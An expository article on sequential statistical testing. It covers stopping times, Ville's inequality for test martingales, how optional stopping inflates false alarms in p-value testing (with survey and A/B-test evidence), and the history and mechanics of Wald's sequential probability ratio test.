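# Deciding at the first threshold crossing in an unending stream of data

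## Streams, stopping times and the first crossing

Sequential analysis is the branch of statistics for data that arrive over time, when the number of observations isn't fixed in advance. An analyst examines the data as they arrive, and the usual rule is to stop and act the first time a running measure of the evidence reaches a threshold. Abraham Wald, Francis Anscombe, Herbert Robbins and others worked out the mathematics of such rules in the 1940s and 1950s. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, date a renewed period of work on them to about 2017.

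An online shop wants to know whether a new order page sells better than the old one. Its server shows each visitor one of the two pages at random, with equal probability, and the shop records which page each sale came from. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe such experiments, known as A/B tests, as standard practice online and say that most run with little formal planning. The sales form a *stream*, a sequence of observations that arrives over time and has no planned last item. If the new page is better, every week of waiting costs the shop money, but if the shop switches after three sales, it may be acting on luck.

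The *null hypothesis* is that the new page makes no difference. Each sale is then equally likely to come from either page, so the record of sales behaves like tosses of a fair coin, with heads for a sale from the new page. The shop keeps this hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The *alternative hypothesis* is a specific rival claim, for example that the new page sells three times as well as the old one, so that heads come up with probability 3/4. A *false alarm*, or type I error, means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true.

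Two common measures of evidence are the *p-value* and the *likelihood ratio*. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If eight of the first ten sales came from the new page, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses, which is 56/1024, or about 0.055. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A head has probability 3/4 under the alternative and 1/2 under the null, so each head multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each tail multiplies it by 0.5. Eight heads and two tails give a ratio of about 6.4.

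A *look* is an inspection of the data gathered so far, at which the shop could stop. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value at a single look planned in advance is 0.05 or below with probability at most 5%. But if a shop looks after every sale and stops as soon as the p-value is that low, its sample size depends on the data. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that the 5% limit holds at each fixed sample size but typically fails at one chosen this way.

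### Recognising the moment to stop

In *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) imagine a laboratory that takes in subjects one at a time and decides after each whether to continue. It may stop because the effect looks large, because money ran out sooner than expected, or because it has decided to settle for a smaller effect. It may even change its criterion along the way. In every case, the laboratory knows it has reached its stopping point when it gets there.

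A *stopping time* is a moment to stop that can be recognised when it arrives, using only past and present data. Formally, for every t, the information available at time t must determine whether the stopping time equals t. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) summarises this as always being able to tell whether the stopping time is now. The moment may never come. For example, "stop when ten sales in a row have come from the new page" defines a stopping time even in a stream where that never happens, in which case mathematicians set the stopping time to infinity.

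The *first crossing* is the earliest moment at which the running statistic reaches the threshold. It is a stopping time because the shop can tell whether it is happening now from today's value and the earlier ones. The last crossing, the final moment at which the statistic is at or above the threshold, is not a stopping time, because the shop would have to know that the statistic will never be that high again. The moment the evidence peaks is not one either, because it also depends on future values. Both can be identified once the stream is complete, but nobody can act on them as they happen.

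### Eight paths

Suppose someone who doubts the null hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every toss. Heads multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet favours neither side. The multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 are also the ones in the likelihood ratio above, so the bettor's wealth always equals the likelihood ratio of a 3/4 coin against a fair one. The example uses three tosses and a threshold of 1.5, which is far too low for real use but convenient here. If the coin is fair, all eight paths are equally likely.

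| Tosses | Wealth after toss 1 | after toss 2 | after toss 3 | Reaches 1.5? | Highest wealth, counting the starting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 | at toss 1 | 3.375 |
| HHT | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 | at toss 1 | 2.25 |
| HTH | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | at toss 1 | 1.5 |
| HTT | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | at toss 1 | 1.5 |
| THH | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | no | 1.125 |
| THT | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | no | 1 |
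| TTH | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | no | 1 |
| TTT | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | no | 1 |

Four of the eight paths reach the threshold of 1.5, all at the first toss, but only HHH is still at or above it after the third. So the probability that the wealth is at or above 1.5 at the third look is 1/8, while the probability that it reaches 1.5 at some look is 1/2. With the same coin and threshold, an analyst who stops at the first crossing therefore runs a higher risk of a false alarm than one who looks only once, at the end.

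The table also shows why the bettor cannot use the peak as a signal to stop. After an opening head the wealth is 1.5, which is the peak over the three tosses on HTT but not on HHT. The bettor would have to choose before knowing which path the tosses will follow.

On the fourth toss, the path THHH climbs to 1.6875, so nine of the sixteen paths have now reached the threshold. The probabilities of being at or above 1.5 at each of the four tosses are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 5/16, all smaller than 9/16. The *ever-crossing probability* is the chance, if the null hypothesis is true, that the statistic reaches the threshold at any time. For this bet, summing the probabilities of a first crossing at each toss over an endless run gives about 0.64. The chance of being above the threshold at a given toss tends to zero as the tosses continue, because a head and a tail together multiply the wealth by 0.75 and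 a fair coin produces them in roughly equal numbers.

The probability of ever crossing the threshold is 0.64, even though there are endless opportunities to cross it. With p-values, that probability is usually 1.

### Ville's inequality

The bettor's wealth is an example of a *test martingale*, the wealth of someone who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair if the null is true. By definition, if the null is true, the expected wealth after the next observation, given the data so far, equals the present wealth. The wealth also never falls below zero, so the bettor cannot bet borrowed money. The French mathematician Jean Ville studied such processes in 1939. According to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, every test martingale against a single null distribution is a likelihood ratio for some alternative, so anyone who chooses how to bet also chooses an alternative,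 knowingly or not.

By *Ville's inequality*, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that a test martingale ever reaches c is at most 1/c.

For the proof, let the bettor quit at the first crossing. From the moment the wealth reaches c, the bettor stakes nothing more and the wealth stays where it is. Quitting is allowed because the first crossing is a stopping time, and the bettor knows when to do it. It also leaves the game fair, since a stake of nothing neither gains nor loses on average. So after any number n of observations the expected wealth of the bettor who quits is still 1. Now split the possible streams into those that have crossed by observation n and those that have not. On the first kind the bettor holds at least c. On the second kind the bettor holds at least zero. Therefore

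1 = expected wealth at observation n ≥ c × P(a crossing by observation n),

and the probability of a crossing by observation n is at most 1/c. The right-hand side does not depend on n. Letting n grow without end gives the same limit for the probability of ever crossing.

In the example the bound is 1/1.5, or 2/3. If the bettor stops at 1.5, the four paths that start with heads all end at 1.5, for a total of 6. The other four end at 1.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, for a total of 2. The average over all eight paths is 8/8 = 1, as the proof requires. The probability of crossing within three tosses is 1/2, which is below the bound of 2/3.

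Part of the gap between 1/2 and 2/3 is wealth on paths that have not yet crossed. In the long run those paths either cross or lose their wealth, and the remaining gap, between 0.64 and 0.67, comes from *overshoot*, the amount by which the statistic exceeds the threshold when it first crosses. On THHH, the last head takes wealth from 1.125 to 1.6875, skipping 1.5. Average wealth is fixed, so this excess leaves less for other paths to cross with. A bettor whose wealth goes in a single round to 1.5 with probability 2/3, and to 0 otherwise, has no overshoot and meets the bound exactly. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) proves a more general result, with thresholds that may rise over time and a martingale that attains the limit in every case. So 1/c is the best possible bound for test martingales in general, though the true crossing probability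 for a particular bet may be lower.

Ville's inequality can fail without the ban on credit. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and doubles the stake after every loss, staking 1, then 2, then 4, and borrowing as needed. The gambler holds exactly 2 after the first win, which eventually comes with probability 1, whereas Ville's inequality would allow a probability of at most 1/2 of reaching 2. The proof breaks at the step that assumes the gambler's wealth is at least zero on non-crossing streams, since here it may be a large debt.

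The proof does not need fair odds, however. *SCARCE* (2026) uses the same argument for a *supermartingale*, a wealth that stays level or falls on average, as a gambler's does when the house takes a cut. The expected wealth of the bettor who quits is then at most 1, and the conclusion still holds.

Markov's inequality says that, at any one fixed time, a nonnegative quantity with mean 1 has probability at most 1/c of reaching c. Ville showed that the same limit covers all times at once. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) illustrates this with a very large number of simulated games that each run for ever, of which no more than about one in twenty will ever cross a threshold of 20. A threshold of 20 therefore holds false alarms to 5%. On the scale of evidence in *Logic of subjective probability* (2023), a wealth above 100 counts as decisive, and someone betting against a true null hypothesis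 has at most a 1% chance of ever finding decisive evidence.

The limit also applies from any later point, based on the bettor's wealth at that time. After an opening tail, the bettor holds 0.5 and must triple it to reach 1.5, so the chance of ever doing so is at most 1/3, and for this bet it is about 0.28. The bettor can still reach the threshold after a bad start, but a false alarm is then less likely.

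### From a wealth to a decision

The shop needs to decide whether to switch pages, and a *sequential test* turns its wealth into that decision. At each look, the test outputs 0 for "not enough evidence yet" or 1 for "reject the null hypothesis", so its record reads 0,0,0,1,1,1 and so on. The test has level α, say 5%, if the probability that it ever outputs 1 when the null hypothesis is true is at most α. A test built from a test martingale outputs 0 until the wealth reaches 1/α and 1 from then on. Ville's inequality guarantees that this test has level α.

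Once the record of decisions reaches 1, it stays there. This is a choice, and it adds no false alarms under the guarantee, which concerns only whether a 1 ever appears. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) argues that any test with this kind of guarantee must have the form of zeros followed by ones, unless some other test does better. The wealth, however, can fall after the test rejects. On the path HTT, with the threshold at 1.5, the decisions are 1, 1, 1, while the wealth runs 1.5, 0.75, 0.375. By the third toss the data are more probable under the null hypothesis than under the alternative, but the test still rejects.

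The definition of a level concerns the probability of ever making an error, but most people who run experiments care only about errors at the moment they stop. Howard and colleagues prove that the probability of ever making an error is at most α if and only if the probability of an error at the moment of stopping is at most α for every possible stopping time.

An error at the stopping time is an error at some time, so it is at most as probable as an error ever occurring. The converse uses the first moment at which an error occurs as the stopping time. If an error ever occurs, one occurs at that stopping time, so a limit that holds for every stopping time also limits the probability that an error ever occurs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) handles streams without errors by stopping at observation n at the latest and then letting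 n grow.

In the four-toss example, an error means stopping with wealth at or above 1.5 when the coin is fair. Someone who always stops at the third toss errs with probability 1/8. Someone who stops at the first crossing, or at toss four if there is none, errs with probability 9/16. No stopping rule has a higher error probability, so a guarantee that holds for this one holds for all the others.

Statisticians call a procedure *anytime-valid* if it keeps its error guarantee at every stopping time, planned or not. The laboratory that ran out of money therefore needs no stopping rule, either written beforehand or reconstructed afterwards. Wald's original test does fix its stopping rule in advance, with one threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis and another for accepting it. Confidence sequences extend the same equivalence to estimates, and e-processes extend the betting idea to null hypotheses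 that allow many distributions at once.

Howard and colleagues' result covers stopping times and also moments that can be identified only in hindsight, such as the peak of the wealth. After the experiment, an analyst may pick the look at which the wealth was highest and reject if it was 20 or more. The chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%, because the peak is at least 20 exactly when the wealth was at least 20 at some look.

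But this equivalence holds only for the probability of an error. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove that it fails for the average amount of evidence. The last column of the table shows an example. With a fair coin, the bettor's expected wealth is 1 at any stopping time. If the bettor could always stop at the peak, it would be 12.75/8, or about 1.59. Ramdas and Wang compare quoting the best evidence so far to judging companies by the greatest wealth they ever had.

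Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues (2010), in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability*, worked out which corrections remove the exaggeration. One is to take half the square root of the peak, so a bettor whose wealth once stood at 100 may claim 5, whatever happened later. The size of this reduction suggests that a past peak counts for little once the wealth has fallen back.

Suppose the shop's first three sales come out heads, tails, tails, and the threshold is 1.5. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the first sale, and its error guarantee holds, though it is weak at that threshold. The guarantee doesn't specify what the shop does next. The shop might take the old page down at once, which would end the comparison before anyone could see the two tails. It might keep both pages running and announce that the new one sells better, in which case the announcement would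 stand while the evidence for it weakened. Or it might only have an analyst check the sales records, and the two tails would become part of what the analyst found. Ville's inequality gives the same limit on false alarms in all three cases. When someone acts on a first crossing in a factory, a hospital or a count of votes, is that first decision a final act, a standing verdict or a reason to look closer?

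## Experiments stopped as soon as the result is significant

In the 1930s Joseph Rhine's laboratory tested people for extrasensory perception, the supposed ability to learn things without using the senses, by asking them to guess cards. The standard deck had five cards of each of five symbols, so a guess had a one in five chance of being right. Over 100 independent guesses, a person with no special ability averages 20 hits, with a standard deviation of 4. The *z-score* is the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds its expected value, so 28 hits is a z-score of 2. Luck alone produces a z-score that high about 2% of the time.

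According to Shafer's *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023), the laboratory stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked significant, then combined the z-scores of successive subjects. Joseph Greenwood, a mathematician at Duke University, introduced the term "optional stopping" in 1938 while looking for a way to correct for this. William Feller, a probability theorist, brought the problem to the attention of more statisticians in a 1940 critique.

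Combining the scores makes the problem much worse. Suppose four subjects have no special ability and each stops on first reaching a z-score of 2. The usual method of combining the scores, adding them and dividing by the square root of four, gives a z-score of 4. In an experiment of fixed size, luck produces a z-score of 4 or more about once in 30,000 attempts.

Some of Feller's other criticisms were mistaken. He found long matching runs in the order of decks before and after a shuffle and blamed poor mixing, but a deck with only five symbols produces such runs even when it is shuffled well (Diaconis, 1978, *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*). The objection to optional stopping doesn't depend on the cards and would apply even to a perfectly run experiment.

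Robbins (1952) put the objection in general form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. An unscrupulous experimenter wants an unwary statistician to reject a true null hypothesis. The statistician uses the standard test for a fixed sample size, but nobody has fixed the size in advance, so the experimenter keeps sampling until the result is significant and then hands over the data. Robbins added that the experimenter need not intend deception, since the experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person". In 1954 Francis Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

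### Why the crossing is certain

Suppose the online shop's new page makes no difference. The *standardised sum* is the number of sales from the new page minus the number from the old page, divided by the square root of the total. It behaves like a z-score once there are more than a few sales, so at any fixed number of sales it has about a 5% chance of being above 1.96 or below −1.96. When it is, the two-sided p-value, which counts an excess on either side, is below 0.05.

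Successive looks are correlated because each includes all the earlier data. The correlation between the standardised sums at sale n and a later sale m is √(n/m), which is 0.995 between sales 100 and 101, 0.71 between sales 100 and 200, and 0.1 between sales 100 and 10,000. The next look therefore adds almost nothing to the chance of a false alarm. A much later look carries a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and an endless stream has infinitely many such looks.

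To see why this makes a crossing certain, suppose the shop has not crossed the threshold by sale n, when one page has some lead over the other. That lead is a fixed number, so its effect on the standardised sum shrinks as the square root of the total number of sales grows. At some later sale, the chance of being beyond 1.96 is therefore at least 4%, however the stream began. If the shop misses there too, the same reasoning gives another such sale after it. The chance of missing at k of these sales in a row is at most 0.96^k, which is 13% for k = 50, less than 2% for k = 100, and tends to zero as k grows.

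The argument works for any fixed threshold. Robbins uses the example of 3.09, which a single look exceeds in one direction with probability 0.001. The chance of not having crossed the threshold then shrinks more slowly as data accumulate, but still to zero. Trunk and Coleman, two radar analysts at the US Naval Research Laboratory, proved the same result for a general class of tests in *Repeated Hypothesis Testing on a Growing Data Set* (1982) and conjectured that it holds for most problems.

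For the bettor in the previous section, later looks add less and less risk, and the probability of ever crossing the threshold is only 0.64. With a fixed p-value threshold, the chance of crossing stays at 5% at every look, however many there are.

Robbins relied on the *law of the iterated logarithm*, which also describes how large the excursions become. With probability 1, the standardised sum keeps returning to peaks of about √(2 ln ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This quantity grows without limit, so the sum passes any fixed level infinitely often, but the growth is extremely slow. The quantity is 1.97 at a thousand observations, 2.29 at a million and 2.46 at a billion, and it reaches 3.09 only at about 10^51. The law describes only the long run, and many streams cross a level by chance before this quantity reaches it.

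The wait for a crossing can be very long, and with a fair coin its average is infinite. After a fixed number of tosses, the average squared lead equals the number of tosses. If the average wait were finite, the average squared lead at the first crossing would likewise equal the average number of tosses. This is impossible, because the squared lead at a crossing is at least 1.96², or 3.84, times the number of tosses. Real experimenters eventually give up, so their risk of a false alarm depends on how many times they look before stopping.

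### Two looks, ten looks and more

The simplest case has one look halfway through the data and one at the end. Call the z-score at the first look Z₁ and the z-score of the second half alone Z′. If the null hypothesis is true, they are independent. The z-score for all the data is

Z₂ = (Z₁ + Z′)/√2.

A false alarm happens if Z₁ is beyond 1.96, which has probability 5%, or if Z₁ is within the limits and Z₂ is beyond them. The probability of the second event depends on where Z₁ landed. If Z₁ was 0, then Z′ must exceed 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, in one direction or the other, which happens 0.6% of the time. If Z₁ was 1, then Z′ needs to exceed only 1.77 in the same direction, which happens 3.8% of the time. If Z₁ fell just short of 1.96, the chance is 21%. Averaging over all the values of Z₁ within the limits gives 3.3%, so the total is

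5% + 3.3% = 8.3%.

With two checks at the 5% level, the total chance of a false alarm would be 5% if the checks were identical and 9.75% if they were independent. *Don't Stop Your A/B Tests Partway Through*, by the analytics software company Heap, describes a simulation of 100,000 tests, each checked midway and at the end. False alarms occurred in 8,426 of them.

In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe extended the calculation to many looks at the data in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. They asked how likely a significant result was within the first 50 tests, and whether the increase in this probability becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. They could calculate the answer exactly for coin tosses.

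In a two-sided test at 5% of whether a coin is fair, no result can be significant before the sixth toss. A fair coin lands the same way on all six tosses with probability 2/64, or 3.1%. The next chance of a significant result is at the ninth toss, when eight tosses have landed one way and the odd one out was among the first six. This happens in 12 of the 512 possible sequences, which adds 2.3%. An analyst who tests after every toss therefore has a 5.5% risk of a false alarm by the tenth. An analyst who tests only at the tenth toss has a risk of 2.1%, because so few tosses cannot produce a p-value of exactly 5%.

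The Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* repeats the calculation for longer runs, with one look at the data per toss, by simulating each case 10,000 times. The results agree with nearly all the exact values to the first significant figure.

| Looks, one after every toss | False alarms at a 5% threshold | False alarms at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 1% |
| 20 | 10% | 2% |
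| 50 | 17% | 4% |
| 100 | 23% | 6% |
| 150 | 26% | 7% |

The probability of a false positive within the first 50 tests is about 17%, and the risk has already doubled by the twentieth. Testing at a 1% threshold after each of 100 tosses carries about the same risk as testing once at a 5% threshold.

McPherson's *Statistics* (1974), a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explained to doctors the problem of repeatedly testing accumulating data. Christian Gluud and K. Thorlund describe the note in a 2025 commentary for the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of testing treatments. Ten tests at the 5% level raise the risk of a false positive to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% for each test brings it back to 5%. If the tests were independent, the risk would be 40% and the threshold would have to be about 0.5%. McPherson also wanted the trial's protocol to fix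 the number and timing of the tests, because a threshold of 1.07% keeps the risk at 5% only if there are no more than ten. Later statisticians developed other corrected thresholds for clinical trials.

Ignoring the correlation between looks can also make the chance of a false positive seem too high. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* describes a researcher with a p-value of 0.08 who adds up to four batches of data, each a quarter the size of the original sample, and recomputes the p-value after each. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or below is 19% after the first batch, 18% after the second, 17% after the third and 15% after the fourth. The article puts the chance of a significant result at some stage at two-thirds, which is close to the sum of the four. But a result that is significant after one batch would often be significant after the next as well, so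 the sum counts many researchers more than once. The chance of at least one significant result is about one in three, which is still high for a false positive.

Robbins thought a fixed sample size would often be too rigid, and suggested letting the experimenter stop anywhere between a minimum and a maximum number of observations. He also gave a limit on the risk of a false positive. Suppose the maximum is twice the minimum and the test looks for a positive effect at the 5% level. Among streams that cross the threshold in this range, at least a quarter are still above it at the maximum. Only 5% of all streams are above it at the maximum, so at most 20% can have crossed. If the maximum is ten times the minimum, the same reasoning gives a limit of 42%.

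### How often people do this

A well-known 2010 study by Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap appeared to show that "power posing", standing or sitting in an expansive posture, benefits the person who does it. Carney later disavowed the conclusion, partly because of how the team had checked the data. In a passage that Ramdas and colleagues quote, Carney recalled running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way, which at the time "seemed like saving money". If the team would have stopped at the first significant result, checking after each of the four batches would have made the risk of a false alarm roughly 10%, about twice the stated risk. This calculation leaves out any other choices the team made about the analysis.

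Ramdas and colleagues also cite an anonymous 2012 survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking their results for significance before deciding whether to gather more data. Only 15.6% admitted to stopping earlier than planned because they had found the result they were looking for, and *Big little lies*, a 2023 compendium of ways to reach significance, uses this lower figure for optional stopping. The two questions describe two halves of the same rule, which is to stop if the result is significant and continue if it isn't. In a second group, who knew that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity, the figures were 58% and 22.5%. The incentive raised the second figure more than the first, which suggests that psychologists were more embarrassed about stopping early than about carrying on.

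The 56% figure counts anyone who had done this even once, so it doesn't show how many experiments were affected. Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues (2026), in *Questionable Research Practices*, pooled 20 surveys of this kind and warned that the share of people who admit to a practice at least once is a very imperfect measure of how common it is. Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, analysed a survey from late 2024 that asked how often researchers had engaged in various practices over the past three years, on a scale from never to always. It covered 24 practices, including collecting more data specifically to reach significance. Among about 3,000 researchers, the average answer across the practices they were asked about was between "never" and "rarely", although 29% reported doing at least one of them often or always. The respondents were volunteers, and because the practices ranged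 from peeking to citing unread papers, the survey is better evidence about research habits in general than about peeking.

Students also disagree about checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. In a survey of 36 graduate students in *The psychological reality of the learned “p < .05” boundary* (2024), 20 answered that this is never acceptable, and the other 16 thought it acceptable at least rarely.

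Online experiments allow a more direct measurement, because the testing platform records when each experiment stopped. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) studied such records. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics* describes the data as 76,215 daily observations of more than 2,100 experiments from 2014, run from nearly 1,000 accounts. The paper estimated that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence (a p-value of 0.10), and that about 75% of the tested changes had no effect.

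Berman and colleagues also estimated the *false discovery rate*, the proportion of significant results for which the null hypothesis is true. It was 40% among experiments stopped in this way, compared with 33% without early stopping. The increase is smaller than one might expect from the table of coin tosses. Most changes to a web page do nothing, so a third of the discoveries would have been false anyway, and extra looks also pick up some real effects that a single look would miss. They estimated the expected loss from a false discovery at 1.95% in lift, the relative improvement that an experimenter hopes to gain, assuming that a false discovery ends the search for something better.

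The blog post *Study of p-hacking optional stopping seems p-hacked* (2019) presents a letter from an anonymous reader who doubted the study's evidence that experimenters stopped at the platform's confidence thresholds. The 73% figure is less secure than the underlying records because it depends on separating people who stopped because of the threshold from people who happened to stop near it. Even so, the records show what experimenters did without relying on them to admit it, as the psychologists' surveys had to.

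### What the crossing leaves open

If an experiment stops when the p-value first falls to 5% or below, and the stream of data never ends, it will stop with probability 1 whether the null hypothesis or the alternative is true. The likelihood ratio for the fact that it stopped is therefore 1, so that fact alone does not favor either hypothesis.

A real effect tends to produce an early crossing, so how long the crossing took is informative. A deadline also helps, because it limits the chance of a false alarm. If the shop had committed to giving up after 50 sales, the probability of a crossing by then would have been about 17% under the null hypothesis. Someone who hears only that the result "reached significance" cannot tell whether the chance of a false alarm was 5%, 17% or 100%.

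## Wald's wartime inspection test

Weapons inspectors in the Second World War had many products to test and little time, so they wanted to stop testing as soon as the answer looked clear. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* gives an invented example of the ordinary procedure, in which an inspector fires 1,000 shells from a lot of 50,000 and rejects the lot if five fail. If the fifth failure came at the 400th shell, the inspector could stop there, because the other 600 could not change the verdict. But inspectors also felt justified in stopping when so many or so few shells had failed that the verdict seemed obvious, though it was not yet certain. The US Navy wanted to know whether they were right, and what rule they should use to decide when to stop.

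According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance wanted a rule, specified in advance, for ending an experiment early. He was interested in the chance that anti-aircraft fire would hit an approaching dive bomber. His question went to the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that worked on military problems.

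W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, worked on the problem in 1943 with the economist Milton Friedman. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) quotes Wallis's recollections at length. Wallis and Friedman had noticed that an ordinary test improves if the inspector may stop once the result is certain. A test designed for early stopping might therefore do better still, even if it was less efficient when run to its full length. They doubted they could work out the mathematics quickly, and on a walk down Morningside Drive they discussed giving the idea away, knowing they might get little credit for it.

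They took it to Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the group, who was unenthusiastic at their first meeting. The next day Wald phoned to say that the idea made sense, but that such tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that the tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

The idea of letting early results decide how much more to test predates Wald's test. In 1929 Dodge and Romig proposed taking a small sample first and a larger one only if the batch was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Walter Bartky extended the scheme to many stages, and the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes his version as very close to a special case of Wald's theory. In Britain, George Barnard arrived at Wald's test independently, as Lai's 2001 survey *Sequential Analysis* notes.

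Wald's September 1943 report was restricted. Wojton and colleagues quote his explanation that the National Defense Research Committee wanted to keep the results "out of the reach of the enemy" because the test saved so many observations and was so simple to use. Harold Freeman, the only student in one of Wald's early courses on the subject, recalls in *Abraham Wald* (International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008) that Wald taught from this "green book" while its contents were still classified. Wald published the theory openly in June 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and a government catalogue listed a reprint of the paper with the note "No longer restricted".

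### Two thresholds

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* chooses between two simple hypotheses, each of which fixes the probability of every possible outcome. For a batch of ammunition, as Schneeweiss (2005) explains in *Abraham Wald*, one hypothesis is a failure rate low enough that the buyer wants to accept the batch, and the other is a rate high enough that the buyer wants to reject it. The arithmetic is easier with the coin. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative is that it lands heads with probability 0.6. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses a medical example of the same comparison. In each pair of patients, one gets a blood pressure drug and the other a placebo. If the drug does nothing, the treated patient has the lower reading half the time, and the alternative is that this happens 60% of the time.

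The inspector chooses a false alarm rate, α, and a *miss* rate, β, which is the probability of calling a biased coin fair (a type II error). Here both are 5%.

The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Heads multiplies it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The inspector keeps tossing while the ratio lies between a lower threshold B and an upper threshold A. At the first toss that takes it to A or above, the inspector stops and declares the coin biased. At the first toss that takes it to B or below, the inspector stops and declares it fair. Wald's thresholds are

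A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α),

which come to 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

An inspector could apply the rule by counting heads. After n tosses, the ratio is at least 19 if the number of heads is at least 0.550n + 7.26, and at most 1/19 if the number is at most 0.550n − 7.26. These limits form two parallel lines on a chart of heads against tosses, and the inspector keeps tossing while the count stays between them. At 100 tosses, 63 heads would end the test with the verdict "biased" and 47 with the verdict "fair". Someone who had planned in advance to toss exactly 100 times, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm, could call the coin biased at 59 heads.

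The test ends with probability 1. From anywhere between the thresholds, 27 tails in a row would take the ratio below 1/19. Each new block of 27 tosses therefore has at least a fixed small chance of ending the test, and the probability that no block has ended it tends to zero as the number of blocks grows.

### Where the thresholds come from

Consider a stream that opens with 17 heads. The ratio is 18.5 after the sixteenth and 22.2 after the seventeenth, so the test ends there with the verdict "biased". This sequence is therefore 22.2 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. Every other sequence that ends at the upper threshold also has a ratio of at least A when it gets there, so every one of them is at least A times as probable with the biased coin. Adding up the probabilities of all these sequences, whatever their lengths, gives

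P(verdict "biased", if the coin is biased) ≥ A × P(verdict "biased", if the coin is fair).

The left-hand side is 1 − β, because the test always ends and the biased coin gets the wrong verdict with probability β. The probability on the right is α. So 1 − β ≥ Aα, and A is at most (1 − β)/α.

Each sequence that ends at the lower threshold is at most B times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. The total probability of these sequences is β with the biased coin and 1 − α with the fair one, so β ≤ B(1 − α), and B must be at least β/(1 − α).

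This argument does not require knowing the distribution of the likelihood ratio, the number of tosses or the number of looks. Each sequence is counted once, at the toss where the test stops.

Wald's formulas treat the ratio as if it always landed exactly on a threshold, which would make the inequalities equalities. In practice it usually jumps a little past, as when it goes from 18.5 to 22.2 and crosses 19. This overshoot is small when each observation changes the ratio only slightly. In the coin example, the ratio is less than 19 × 1.2, or 22.8, at an upper exit and more than 0.8/19 at a lower exit. Putting these limits into the equations shows that both true error rates lie between about 4% and 5.1%.

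Overshoot therefore tends to make the test slightly safer than intended. Multiplying out the two inequalities and adding them shows that the sum of the true error rates is never more than α + β. One rate can still slightly exceed its own limit if the other is below its limit by at least as much, so Dörpinghaus, Neri and colleagues (2018) go a little too far in *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* when they state that Wald's thresholds keep both rates within their limits. An inspector who needs a strict 5% limit on each can use thresholds of 20 and 1/20 instead.

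With some coins there is no overshoot. Suppose the null hypothesis is that heads has probability 1/3 and the alternative is that it has probability 2/3. Each head then doubles the likelihood ratio and each tail halves it, so if the thresholds are 32 and 1/32, the ratio lands exactly on one of them when the test ends. Both error rates are exactly 1/33, or about 3.0%.

### How many tosses it takes

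The inspector doesn't know beforehand how long the test will last, but *Wald's identity* gives the average. It concerns sums, so the first step is to take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Each head adds ln 1.2, or 0.182, and each tail subtracts 0.223. With a fair coin the logarithm falls by 0.0204 per toss on average, and with the biased coin it rises by 0.0201. Wald's identity is

average total at stopping = average number of tosses × average change per toss.

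If the number of tosses were fixed, the average total would obviously equal the average change per toss multiplied by the number of tosses. When the number depends on the data, the same result with the average number of tosses needs a proof, because the tosses at the end of a test are not typical. For example, a verdict of "biased" always arrives on a head. The MIT notes write the total as a sum over all possible tosses, counting toss j only if the test is still running. Whether it is still running depends only on the first j − 1 tosses, which are independent of toss j. So toss j contributes the average change per toss multiplied by the probability that the test gets that far. These probabilities add up to the average number of tosses.

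The proof requires the stopping rule to be a stopping time. If the inspector could see toss j before deciding whether to count it, the toss's outcome and the decision to count it would no longer be independent.

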